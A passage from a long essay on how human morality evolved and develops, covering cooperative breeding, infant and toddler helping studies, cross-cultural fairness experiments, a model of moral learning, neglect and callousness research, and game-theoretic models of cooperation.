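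Dependence on help also made mothers more selective. Great ape mothers are so possessive that some carry a dead infant for days. A human mother without support may have more surviving children if she gives up a newborn and tries again in a better year, and mothers in many traditional societies have abandoned babies at birth. Cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys that also breed cooperatively, abandon their young too. Hrdy's *Mothers and Others*, in Natural History, describes a captive colony where mothers had a 12% chance of abandoning their young if older offspring were there to help and a 57% chance if not.

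A human infant therefore had to win its mother over and then attract other people. Hrdy and Burkart think this may be partly why human babies are so fat, at 10–14% of body weight compared with 3–4% in newborn chimpanzees. Fat stores energy for the growing brain, but plumpness may also have been a sign that a baby was healthy and worth the effort. Human babies also attract attention by smiling and babbling at anyone nearby. A baby chimpanzee clings to its mother all day and has little reason to call out, whereas a baby that passes from one person to another can be overlooked. Young marmosets, relatives of the tamarins, babble too, and adults are more likely to approach one that does.

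Babies who could tell what different carers liked, and acted on it, would have received more food and protection. Apes already have some ability to work out what others intend, so selection could build on that. Chimpanzees reared partly by humans point at things they want, which wild ones almost never do, and they are keener to help. Hrdy and Burkart infer that shared care first brought out abilities latent in every ape infant. Selection then favoured the infants with the strongest abilities, and over many generations humans became more interested in other people's thoughts and feelings.

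The advantage need not have been large. Suppose half of all infants died young and a gene for greater attentiveness raised its carriers' chance of survival from 50% to 52%. Carriers would leave 4% more descendants than others. In a simple model that ignores chance, the gene would go from 1% of the population to half of it in about 117 generations, or roughly 2,900 years. Two million years is about 80,000 generations, so there was enough time for such a gene to spread, although the calculation doesn't show whether any existed.

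### From pleasing people to having a conscience

Hrdy and Burkart think that a child who tracks what others want will eventually notice what they think of *him*. Within the first year or so, babies seem to feel something like pride when adults approve and shame when they don't. Older children care a great deal about their reputations. Unlike other apes, they copy even the pointless parts of a demonstration. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has suggested that people who cared about their reputations favoured partners who did too, so that this concern grew stronger over the generations and produced the self-monitoring we call a conscience.

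Some theories of morality begin with punishment instead. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that groups of hunters controlled bullies by expelling or even killing them, and he dated this to about 250,000 years ago. Hrdy and Burkart argue that humans were already sensitive to disapproval by then, because they had needed approval as infants. If so, punishment could have strengthened a conscience that had begun to form much earlier.

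The weak point in the argument is the step from pleasing people to caring about them. An infant who reads his grandmother's mood to get a nut is not being kind to her. Similarly, a cuckoo chick is very good at getting food from its carers, but nobody thinks it cares about them. Selection favors infants who receive care, and a manipulative infant might receive as much as any other. Hrdy and Burkart recognize this difficulty, mentioning that children of three or four use flattery. They think that whether people turn out generous or self-serving depends more on their circumstances and immediate goals than on any inborn moral sense.

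This part of the hypothesis is better at explaining guilt. Wanting approval for its own sake may have helped infants survive, because they sought it all the time and so missed fewer chances to be fed. An adult with the same desire may feel ashamed of something nobody else knows about, particularly if she has adopted the standards of the people who raised her. This fits well with Cohn and colleagues' finding that people return wallets partly because they don't want to see themselves as thieves. But the desire for approval doesn't explain why the finders also cared about the owner.

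### Why carers respond to other people's young

The childhood account also has to explain why alloparents were willing to feed children who were not their own. Hamilton's rule explains some of this willingness. A grandmother shares a quarter of her genes with a grandchild through recent descent. If she can no longer have children, helping the grandchild takes away only from the help she could give other relatives. An older sister shares half of her genes with a full sibling in the same way, and she may be too young to have children yet.

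The feelings that such helpers needed had already evolved in mothers. Gopnik points out that a mammal mother loses every calorie she gives her baby in milk, so the two have a serious conflict of interest. Mammals evolved hormones and brain circuits that lead a mother to put her baby's needs before her own. Other relationships then came to depend on the same hormones and circuits. In prairie voles, rodents whose males stay with their mates and help with the young, attachment between mates involves much the same genes and hormones as maternal care. Hrdy and Burkart report that after a birth in a marmoset group, levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and nursing, rise in all the group's members. In humans, a few hours of close contact with a baby can raise oxytocin in grandparents.

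Griesser, Bennett and colleagues, in *The power of caring touch* (2025), propose that touch links parental care to other bonds. Touch releases oxytocin and a related hormone, which make animals friendlier and better at remembering one another. The animals then spend more time close together and touch more. As evidence that this cycle began with parenting, the researchers cite twelve mammal species that form lasting bonds with unrelated individuals. In all twelve, the young stay with their mothers for a long time, but none has lasting bonds between mates or care by fathers. The pattern is suggestive, although long-lived, sociable animals might bond with both their mothers and unrelated individuals for some other reason.

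The psychologist Stephanie Preston developed the best-known model of how care for infants could lead people to help strangers. She started with rats, whose mothers carry stray pups back to the nest, including pups that aren't their own. A female who has never given birth usually avoids pups at first. In Preston's model, the brain has one system for avoiding the young and another for approaching them. The hormones of pregnancy and birth shift the balance towards approach, and so does spending time with pups.

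Preston argues that humans inherited this system and that it responds to signs of need rather than to kinship. People are most likely to rush to help when they know what to do and the other person is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate need. A stranger who has fallen onto a railway line meets these conditions much as a pup outside the nest does. The model also explains why people sometimes don't help. A bystander who can't swim may stay on the bank, and a written report of a thousand hungry children may move people less than one child crying in front of them.

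Abigail Marsh, a psychologist who studies unusually altruistic people, argues similarly in Edge's *Alloparenting* that altruism towards strangers probably uses brain mechanisms that first evolved for alloparental care, which is caring for other people's children. In her view, humans had to respond to many different needy children, so they became ready to respond to needy people in general.

Marsh has tested this idea on people who gave a kidney to a stranger, unpaid and with no reason to expect anything back. In 2014 she and her colleagues compared brain scans of 19 donors with those of 20 other volunteers. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in detecting fear, and it responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. The donors were also better at recognising fear in others. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern.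 Later work by Marsh's group found that when donors saw others in distress, their amygdala was more closely coupled with a midbrain region active in parental care in other mammals.

These results fit the theory, but the samples are small and the amygdala does many things besides respond to infants. The scans also came after the donations, so they can't rule out that giving a kidney changed the donors. A harder problem for Preston's model is that these donors usually see nobody in distress. They may read about the waiting list and then go through months of medical tests. A quick response to a frightened face could explain why some people find the list upsetting, but going through with the donation also takes deliberation.

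### The group-service experiment

Hrdy's hypothesis implies that species whose members share infant care should also help one another more in other ways. Burkart, Allon and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014), which studied 24 groups from 15 primate species, ranging from lemurs to chimpanzees. Three of the groups were kindergarten children in Zurich. To measure unsolicited help, the researchers designed a task in which an animal could feed its companions but not itself.

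The experimenters put a sliding board outside the cage with a food bowl at one end and a handle at the other. Pulling the handle brought the bowl within reach of the cage, and when the animal let go, the bowl slid back. The bowl was more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal that pulled couldn't reach the food, but another animal could take it while the first held the board in place.

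All the animals first learned to use the handle to feed themselves. Each group then had five test sessions, each with 70 chances to feed somebody else. These alternated with control sessions in which the bowl was empty, so that animals that just liked pulling the handle wouldn't be counted as helping. Groups that kept feeding their companions had another round in which a fine mesh blocked the food, since animals that pulled to help should gradually stop once pulling was useless. Burkart and colleagues scored each group on the last two test sessions, after the animals had had plenty of chances to learn that they would get no food themselves.

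Members of species that relied more on care from individuals other than the mother fed one another more. One group of lion tamarins delivered the food in 98.6% of trials in its last regular session, while the lion-tailed macaques delivered none in their last two. The researchers compared this explanation with seven others, using a score based on how closely each fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Zero marks the best explanation in each column, and statisticians usually take a gap of more than ten to mean that the worse one has almost no support.

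| What might predict helping | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Infant care by others than the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split up and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |

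Pair bonds and tolerance each predicted some helping on their own, but these effects disappeared once the researchers took infant care into account. Brain size had a weak effect, and larger-brained species helped less, not more. The children came within one standard deviation (0.85) of the line that Burkart and colleagues had fitted to the other primates. The team concluded that early humans probably became so helpful for the same reason marmosets did, because they started to share the care of their young. They suggested that the help extended beyond relatives because forager bands contain several couples and their in-laws, so a general readiness to help the people around you would have been useful.

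The experiment is well designed, but it provides less evidence than 24 groups might suggest. Eleven of the 15 species contributed only one group each. Apart from humans, the only primates with extensive feeding by helpers are marmosets and tamarins, which belong to one subfamily, so the result depends heavily on two evolutionary events, one in that subfamily and one in our own ancestry. The researchers adjusted for relatedness between species, but this does not increase the number of independent cases. All seven marmoset and tamarin groups also lived at the same research station in Zurich, while the other animals came from zoos and other centres. Kindergarten children have had years of adults telling them to share, so their score reflects upbringing as well as evolution.

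Marsh cites the link between alloparenting and altruism across primates as evidence about sacrifices made to help unrelated individuals, "even strangers". But in the experiment, the animals needed little effort to pull a handle, and they fed companions from their own cage, often family members.

### Meerkats, marmosets and other difficulties

In 2015 the biologists Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe, who had both studied meerkats in the wild, criticised the broader claim that cooperative breeding makes animals more socially intelligent or considerate. They argued that simple rules can be enough to guide helpers and that, across mammals and birds, cooperative breeders do not consistently do better on social tasks than related species that breed in other ways.

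Their earlier work on meerkats, small African mongooses that breed cooperatively, gives an example. Adult meerkats teach pups to handle scorpions by bringing them dead ones, then live ones without a sting, and finally intact ones. The adults respond to the sound of the pups' begging and do not need to think about what the pups know, even though they seem to be paying careful attention to each pup's progress. When the researchers played recordings of older pups' begging to a group with young pups, the adults brought more live prey.

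Later experiments have given mixed support to Burkart and colleagues. In 2020, Lisa Horn and colleagues ran a similar food-giving test on eight species of the crow family and found more helping in the cooperative breeders. This matters because birds are only distantly related to primates. Colonial nesting also went with more helping, but only in males, so shared care was not the only factor linked to helping. In 2021, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues found that chimpanzees in an African sanctuary would put themselves at some disadvantage to let their companions have juice, and did so more in groups whose members were more tolerant of one another. Here tolerance made a difference within a single species, one that doesn't breed cooperatively. Bonobos, which are known for their tolerance, did not help in a group-service test in 2022.

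Cooperative breeding isn't enough to produce morality. Hrdy and Burkart estimate that it occurs in about 9% of bird species (roughly 900) and perhaps 3% of mammals. Darwin's hive-bees also share the care of their young. Marmosets offer food without being asked, but they don't help more when others are watching, and no primate other than humans seems to mind whether its companions follow local customs. Cooperative breeders can also be ruthless. A dominant female meerkat will drive out subordinate females and kill their pups, because the group can feed only so many young and she wants the helpers for her own.

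Hrdy and Burkart argue that humans combined two things that other animals have separately. Marmosets share the care of their young but have small brains, and they may be unable to imagine how they look to others. Chimpanzees have more of that ability but get little care from anyone except their mothers. An ape that already understood something about other minds, and then began to share the care of its young, could develop in a way that neither marmosets nor chimpanzees did. This is reasonable, and it explains why marmosets have no conscience. But humans are the only living species with this combination, so there is no second case to compare. Evidence for parts of the hypothesis, such as the tests on crows, can support it, but the claim about the combination remains uncertain.

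Hrdy's hypothesis predicts that mothers will sometimes abandon newborns, even though the same history is supposed to have made humans so caring. Mothers who depended on help evolved to take account of whether they had any, as tamarin mothers do. Abandonment is, however, evidence against the idea that selection gave people unconditional love for every child. If Hrdy is right, adults evolved to prefer infants who looked healthy and arrived at a good time. The conviction that a sick baby matters as much as a strong one must then have another source, or at least further support.

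### Care, contracts and the sum of welfare

How much of ethics this history can explain depends on what sort of attitude care is. Gopnik argues that it differs from both of the models that philosophers and economists usually apply to morality. In a contract, independent people each give up something in order to get something else. A baby has nothing to offer and cannot agree to terms, and a good mother does not keep an account of what he owes her. The carer has more power than the person she cares for, and she uses it to help him become independent of her. (The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton relies on the same asymmetry when he proposes giving AI systems maternal instincts.)

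Caring for someone also differs from maximizing everyone's total welfare. Parents may spend years looking after a dying child even when they seem to lose more than the child gains, and most people admire them for it. These parents would not feel obliged to do the same for every child with that illness. Gopnik thinks people become attached to someone by looking after them, rather than the other way round.

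The childhood account best explains care for people who are close by and helpless. Hamilton's rule already explains why people love their relatives' children. Shared infant care helps explain why they also come to love an unrelated child, as adoptive parents do. Home nurses and teachers can become attached to the people in their care in the same way.

A long childhood partly explains guilt, through the infant's need for approval, but it explains punishment less well. A carer who responds to need has no obvious reason to punish a cheat when doing so harms the carer too, and the other primates that share infant care do not seem to police one another's conduct. Fairness and promise-keeping are even harder to explain, because they involve people of roughly equal standing who can each hold the other to an obligation. Care for one's own can even work against these norms, as when an official gives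 a job to his nephew.

A long childhood can explain how concern for strangers begins, but not how it becomes impartial. It explains why a stranger's distress can move people at all, and why they feel tender towards animals that look or sound like infants. But a response to visible need favours whoever is nearby. Gopnik warns that intense devotion to loved ones may leave us indifferent or even hostile to everybody else, and she notes that several traditions have treated this as a problem to work on. The Confucian philosopher Mengzi started from feelings for parents, siblings and children and asked how to extend them to a whole state. In Buddhist loving-kindness meditation, people begin by thinking of someone they love, then try to feel the same way about strangers, and later about enemies. People would hardly need such exercises if a long childhood had already made them care about everyone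 equally.

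## How much of morality do children learn?

Mengzi's advice and the meditation exercises assume that people can learn to care about others they used to ignore. The childhood account depends on this kind of learning as well as on natural selection, because adults spend years showing children whose interests count. Children may get their moral concern entirely from this teaching, or adults may only direct motives that children already have. To find out, researchers have tested babies who have had little teaching, compared children across societies, and studied children who grew up without a steady carer or who seem unmoved by other people's distress.

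### Do babies judge those who help and hinder?

In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom put on a puppet show for sixteen ten-month-olds and twelve six-month-olds. A wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. Sometimes another shape pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each baby a choice between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the babies had chosen at random, 26 or more of the 28 would have picked the helper less than twice in a million repetitions of the experiment.

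The preference disappeared when the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and did not move by itself. Hamlin and her colleagues also tested smaller groups with a neutral shape that neither helped nor hindered. In each age group, seven of eight babies chose the helper over the neutral shape, and seven of eight chose the neutral shape over the hinderer. Many people concluded that babies judge others morally before they can talk.

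Other laboratories got mixed results. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so babies might just like whichever shape they had seen right before the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the eyes of Scarf's climber did not point uphill, so babies may not have understood that it was trying to reach the top.

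The ManyBabies group, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, then repeated the hill study on a much larger scale, with Hamlin taking part. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567. In the version with a climber, 49.34% chose the helper, and in the version with a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

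About 300 babies saw the version with a climber, so the margin of error is roughly six percentage points. Even a true preference of two babies in three is therefore very unlikely in this experiment, and the original result was 93%. The babies watched the show on a screen, while Hamlin's watched it live, and the researchers had to leave out more than four babies in ten. These differences might have weakened a preference, but they are unlikely to have hidden one as strong as the original.

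Defenders of early moral judgement now rely more on other scenes. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a recording in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. The infants looked more at the puppet that returned the ball. But when a puppet acted out of character in one of five scenes, the evidence for a preference was mixed, and there was none when the out-of-character act came first. People are seldom consistent, so a baby who can't allow for one lapse will struggle to judge anyone's character. Woo and colleagues argue that the overall preference for helpers is robust because it survives in analyses that pool many studies, including failed replications. A pooled result is less convincing if small studies with striking results were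 more likely to be published.

Babies may also use these scenes to infer who cares about whom. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed a similar hill scene to infants of 14 and 15 months, with 52 in each experiment. The characters then moved to a new place where a wall blocked the climber's way. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and they looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer moved the wall, compared with 17.2 seconds when the former helper did, apparently because they expected the helper to go on helping. When a new character needed help, the averages were 19.4 and 19.6 seconds, so the infants showed no sign of expecting the helper to be kind to everybody.

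Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants see help as a sign that one individual cares about another, rather than as a sign of good character. Some other experiments have found that infants do expect an individual to behave the same way towards newcomers, so the question remains open. It seems safe to say that children keep track of who helps whom by early in their second year, but it is much less certain that they prefer helpers in their first. Even a strong preference would not amount to a moral judgement, because a baby could like a helpful character without thinking that the other character had done anything wrong.

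### Toddlers who help for nothing

The evidence that young children help others is stronger than the evidence that babies judge others for helping. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. In one task, an adult the children hardly knew dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it without success. In another, he walked into a cupboard door with his hands full. He never asked for help and gave no thanks or reward. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and 84% of the helpful acts came within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at the child. Children seldom handed over a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose, so they were not just returning objects.

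Warneken and Tomasello later gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. Once the toys stopped, these children helped less often than children who had received only praise or nothing. If children helped mainly to get things, those who had received toys should have helped at least as often as the others.

A child might still help to please the adult. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tested this in 2012 by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is tense or concerned. The children's pupils narrowed about as much when somebody else helped an adult as when they helped him themselves, but stayed wide when nobody did. The children seem to have wanted the adult to get what he needed, whether or not they got the credit.

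Teaching may still be important. According to *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, a review of research on the first two years, young children around the world are eager to join in with adults' chores, and helping develops through exchanges with carers who encourage and praise it. In 2017, Audun Dahl and colleagues tested the effect of encouragement and praise on 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. Infants under 15 months helped twice as often when they were encouraged and praised, and went on helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped just as much without it. Encouragement seems to get children started on helping, after which they need less of it.

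A child who hands over a peg also gives up almost nothing. Margarita Svetlova and colleagues tested children of 18 and 30 months in 2010 and found them least willing to help when helping meant giving up something of their own, such as a blanket. Much of adult morality concerns sacrifices of this kind.

### Where societies differ

In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues compared kindness that didn't require giving up a reward with kindness that did. They studied 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies, including city-dwellers in Los Angeles, Himba herders in Namibia and Aka foragers in central Africa. In one game, a child chose either one reward for herself or one each for herself and another child. In the other, she chose either two rewards for herself or one each.

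When children could be generous without giving up a reward, they became steadily more generous with age in all six societies, and the societies differed little. When generosity meant giving up a reward, children in all six became less generous as they approached middle childhood, which begins at around six or seven. After that the societies diverged, as children increasingly acted like the adults around them.

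In a study published in 2015, Peter Blake and colleagues examined fairness in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven countries. The two children sat facing each other, and an experimenter laid out sweets for them. One child decided whether both would get their sweets or both would get nothing. Sometimes the offer was one sweet for the deciding child and four for the other, and sometimes it was the other way round.

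By middle childhood, children in all seven countries were turning down offers that gave them less than the other child. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did they also turn down offers that gave them more, and they began to do so later. A child who gives up four sweets because the other child would get only one is paying to avoid an unfair advantage. Disliking a smaller share may need little teaching, since envy alone could produce it. But if children everywhere came to dislike a larger share without being taught to, it is hard to see why it appeared in only three of the countries. (Children elsewhere might still object to unfair advantages in other situations, for instance when somebody has worked for the reward.)

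These experiments suggest that children start out willing to help when it requires little sacrifice, grow more careful about their own interests, and then learn how much their society expects them to give up. On this account, they do not simply become kinder as adults teach them.

### How a child could work out whose welfare counts

Adults seldom tell a small child how much a cousin matters compared with a stranger. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how a child could infer this by watching what people do. In the model, each person gives a weight to her own welfare and to several kinds of relationship, such as kin, members of her group, people she trades favours with, and people in general. A nephew counts both as kin and as a person, so his aunt adds those two weights.

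Suppose a girl watches her mother decide who should get some spare food. The food would do a nephew 2 units of good and a hungrier stranger 4. The girl thinks her mother is equally likely to put family first or to be nearly impartial. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out groups and favours.

| | Family first | Nearly impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on herself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on kin | 0.4 | 0.1 |
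| Weight on people in general | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of feeding the nephew | 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1) × 2 = 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.4) × 2 = 0.5 |
| Value of feeding the stranger | 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Chance that she feeds the stranger | 18% | 82% |

The first 0.5 in each product is what remains after the mother's weight on herself. People in the model usually choose the more valuable option but sometimes make mistakes. With the setting that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in their simulations, the chance of feeding the stranger is

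1 / (1 + e^(−5 × *d*)),

where *d* is the value of feeding the stranger minus the value of feeding the nephew.

If the mother feeds the stranger, the girl should favour the explanation that made this choice more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her mother is nearly impartial rises from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18) = 82%. If the girl sees the same choice again, it rises to about 95%.

The girl can now predict decisions of a kind she has never seen, such as whether her mother would give up 1 unit of her own welfare to bring a different stranger 4. A nearly impartial mother would value this at −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 and do it 82% of the time. A mother who put family first would value it at −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 and do it 18% of the time. After two observations, the girl should think there is about a 79% chance that her mother would make the sacrifice. A few examples could teach a child a general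 rule about people she has never met in this way.

Knowing her mother's values doesn't give the girl a reason to adopt them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore assume that children want their own weights to be close to those of the people they value, starting with a carer they are attached to. Suppose the girl values her mother three times as much as her uncle, and her mother gives people in general a weight of 0.4 while her uncle gives them 0.1. The girl will settle on a weight of (3 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.325.

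Copying can only mix existing values, so the model also includes people's desire for consistent values. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned to value black people less, but he becomes fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group. Hatred of one person can instead narrow someone's concern.

In a simulation with 20 people per generation, people at first cared mainly about their kin and their own group. When a quarter of each generation grew attached to somebody chosen at random, broader concern dominated after three generations. When people formed attachments mostly with those they already met often, the change took about ten generations. It hardly happened when people had no wish for consistency.

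Because these are simulations, they show only that such learning is possible. The model has to assume that children are born inclined to give some weight to other people's welfare, and that they become attached to a carer. Attachment matters because the model multiplies the girl's wish to agree with each person by how much she values that person. If she valued nobody, every product would be zero, and she would have no reason to adopt her mother's values, however well she understood them.

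Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, think that much more must be inborn. They point out that the behaviour that left the most descendants differed between kinds of relationship. Friends stop helping someone who never returns a favour, but close relatives often carry on. Sharing food widely makes more sense when success in hunting depends on luck than when it depends on effort. Cosmides and colleagues infer that people evolved separate systems for dealing with relatives, friends, mates and rivals, each producing its own feelings about how people ought to behave.

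This is a good argument against a single inborn rule for every relationship. It is weaker against the idea that children copy their elders, who may already have found out which rules work. Children would still need some motive for copying, though. The toddlers whose pupils relaxed when somebody else helped seem to have cared about the result, not only about pleasing an adult.

### When nobody brings a child up

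If inborn motives developed by themselves, children who grew up without attentive carers should still come to care about others. The best evidence on this comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in Romania in 2000. They studied 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months at the start, in state institutions where staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to foster families, which the project recruited and supported. The rest received the authorities' usual care.

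Random choice makes this study unusually informative. In ordinary life, families might pick the healthiest or friendliest children, who would have done better anyway.

At three and a half, 49% of the foster children were securely attached, meaning that they turned to their carer for comfort and calmed down when they got it. The same was true of 18% of the children who received the usual care and 65% of those who had always lived with their families.

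When the children were about twelve, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues measured their callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt, little concern for others' feelings and shallow emotions. Children who had lived in institutions scored higher than those who had not. Among boys, those the project had placed in foster care scored lower than those in the usual-care group, but the researchers found no such effect in girls. The difference among boys seemed to come mainly from how carers responded when a boy was upset, rather than how warm they were in general.

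Many children in the usual-care group eventually moved to families too, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of foster care. But neglect also harmed the children's intelligence and mental health, and some of the callousness may have resulted from that damage. The difference between boys and girls needs confirmation, because each group was small. Still, the study is good evidence that neglect can keep concern for others from developing normally.

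### Ordinary families, callous children

Some children have strong callous-unemotional traits even though they grow up in ordinary families. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues asked teachers in England and Wales to rate seven-year-olds from 3,687 pairs of twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while other twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably account for part of its variation. Viding's team estimated that genetic differences explained 67% of the gap between the most callous children and the rest. They found little sign that growing up in the same household made twins similarly callous.

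This is consistent with the Bucharest results, because heritability describes why people differ within the conditions a study covers. Nearly all the twins had families, so neglect could not account for much of the difference between them. Similarly, if every child in a country had enough to eat, most differences in height would be genetic, even though starvation stunts growth.

Callous children generally understand other people. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, which include callous-unemotional traits, with autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but said they cared less about the victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but did not report the same lack of concern. In terms of the model, a callous boy could infer his mother's values correctly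 and see no reason to share them.

Parents can still make a difference. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues published a study of 561 adopted children whose birth mothers had little or no part in raising them. Children whose birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous behaviour at 27 months. But this inherited risk had much less effect if the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. A child who responds weakly to other people's distress may need more encouragement than most, and ordinary parents may not know to provide it.

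Upbringing therefore seems to shape motives that it cannot create alone. A long childhood gives children time to learn how their society expects them to act on those motives, and people to learn from. The length may matter because children in the six societies House and colleagues studied had to reach middle childhood before they began to follow local adults in giving up something of their own to share with others. A chimpanzee of that age can already feed itself, but a human child still has years of dependence ahead, and seems to learn much of what her society considers fair during those years.

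## When does natural selection favour cooperative feelings?

Adults can teach children to be fair only if fair people have left enough descendants to do the teaching. But when random partners play a prisoner's dilemma only once, defectors have more offspring than cooperators, and guilt just makes a person easier to exploit.

Supporters of the cooperation account have used models to find several conditions under which cooperators do better, involving how often people meet, whom they meet, and what they can find out about each other. In these models, people don't have to work out that cooperation benefits them, because gratitude for favours and anger at cheats can lead them to act as a good strategist would.

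### Meeting the same person again

In 1981 William Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Whether it can resist defectors depends on the chance, *w*, that each round will be followed by another. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*), so two tit-for-tat players, who each earn 3 points a round, earn 3/(1 − *w*) each on average.

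A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round against tit for tat and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Tit for tat does at least as well among its own kind if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2.

A more cunning player defects and cooperates in turn. Against tit for tat she earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²) in total. Tit for tat resists her if

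3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 2/3.

Axelrod and Hamilton proved that if neither of these players can beat tit for tat, no other strategy can. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat is therefore unbeatable only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, which means an average of three rounds or more.

Tit for tat also has to be able to spread when it is rare. Suppose *w* is 0.9, so pairs play ten rounds on average. In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round and earns 9 in total, while defectors earn 10 each when they play one another. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. The strategy therefore spreads if more than about one in 21 of its users' games are with each other, because at that share their average equals the defectors' 10 (30/21 + 9 × 20/21 = 10). A few cooperative families living close together might be enough.

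Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that theorists have made conflicting claims about how stable such cooperation is. Among tit-for-tat players, people who always cooperate do as well as everyone else, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Mistakes also disrupt cooperation. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. A player who sometimes forgives can end this cycle. With these payoffs and a very long game, she can overlook up to a third of defections before others do better by exploiting her.

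Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that human emotions regulate exchanges of this kind. Liking someone leads people to do them a favour. Gratitude makes the other person want to return it, and anger keeps the helper from being cheated repeatedly. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends before losing a useful partner.

This explains a good deal about how people treat friends and neighbours, but people also cooperate with strangers they do not expect to see again. Some researchers reply that such meetings were once too rare to be worth handling differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, doubt this. A cautious player could defect in the first round and start cooperating only if there was a second. In experiments, people also adjust their behaviour quite accurately to the chance of another round. Even lifelong neighbours may rarely be able to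 save each other's lives or betray each other for a large gain, so the most important choices may have been unlikely to recur.

### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperators can also succeed in games that people play only once, provided that they meet other cooperators more often than chance would bring about. Suppose that players inherit their choice, and let assortment be *r*. This means that a player meets somebody of the same type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a fraction *p* of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

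cooperator: 3[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]

defector: 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*p*.

When cooperators are very rare, *p* is close to zero, so a cooperator averages 3*r* and a defector averages 1. Cooperators spread if *r* is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, *p* is close to one, so a cooperator averages 3 and a defector averages 5 − 4*r*. Cooperators resist defectors only if *r* is above 1/2. Between these values of *r*, selection produces a mixture of cooperators and defectors. If *r* is 0.4, for example, rare cooperators increase until they make up a third of the population.

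People who live near their relatives more often meet others who share their genes, but this doesn't always favour cooperation. Suppose a woman helps her neighbour raise an extra child, who grows up to take land that another neighbour's child would have had. If both neighbours are equally related to her, her genes have become no more common. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this the cancellation effect. For selection to favour cooperation, it has to take place between closer relatives, or closer neighbours, than competition does. They add that members of a hunter-gatherer group are about as closely related as members of a chimpanzee or gorilla group, so relatedness alone is unlikely to explain why humans cooperate so much more.

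### Partly Kantian preferences

So far, the players have inherited fixed choices. In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked instead what people would evolve to want. They considered a type of person they named *Homo moralis*, who partly follows Immanuel Kant's advice to act as you could want everyone to act. If π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*, this person tries to maximise

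(1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

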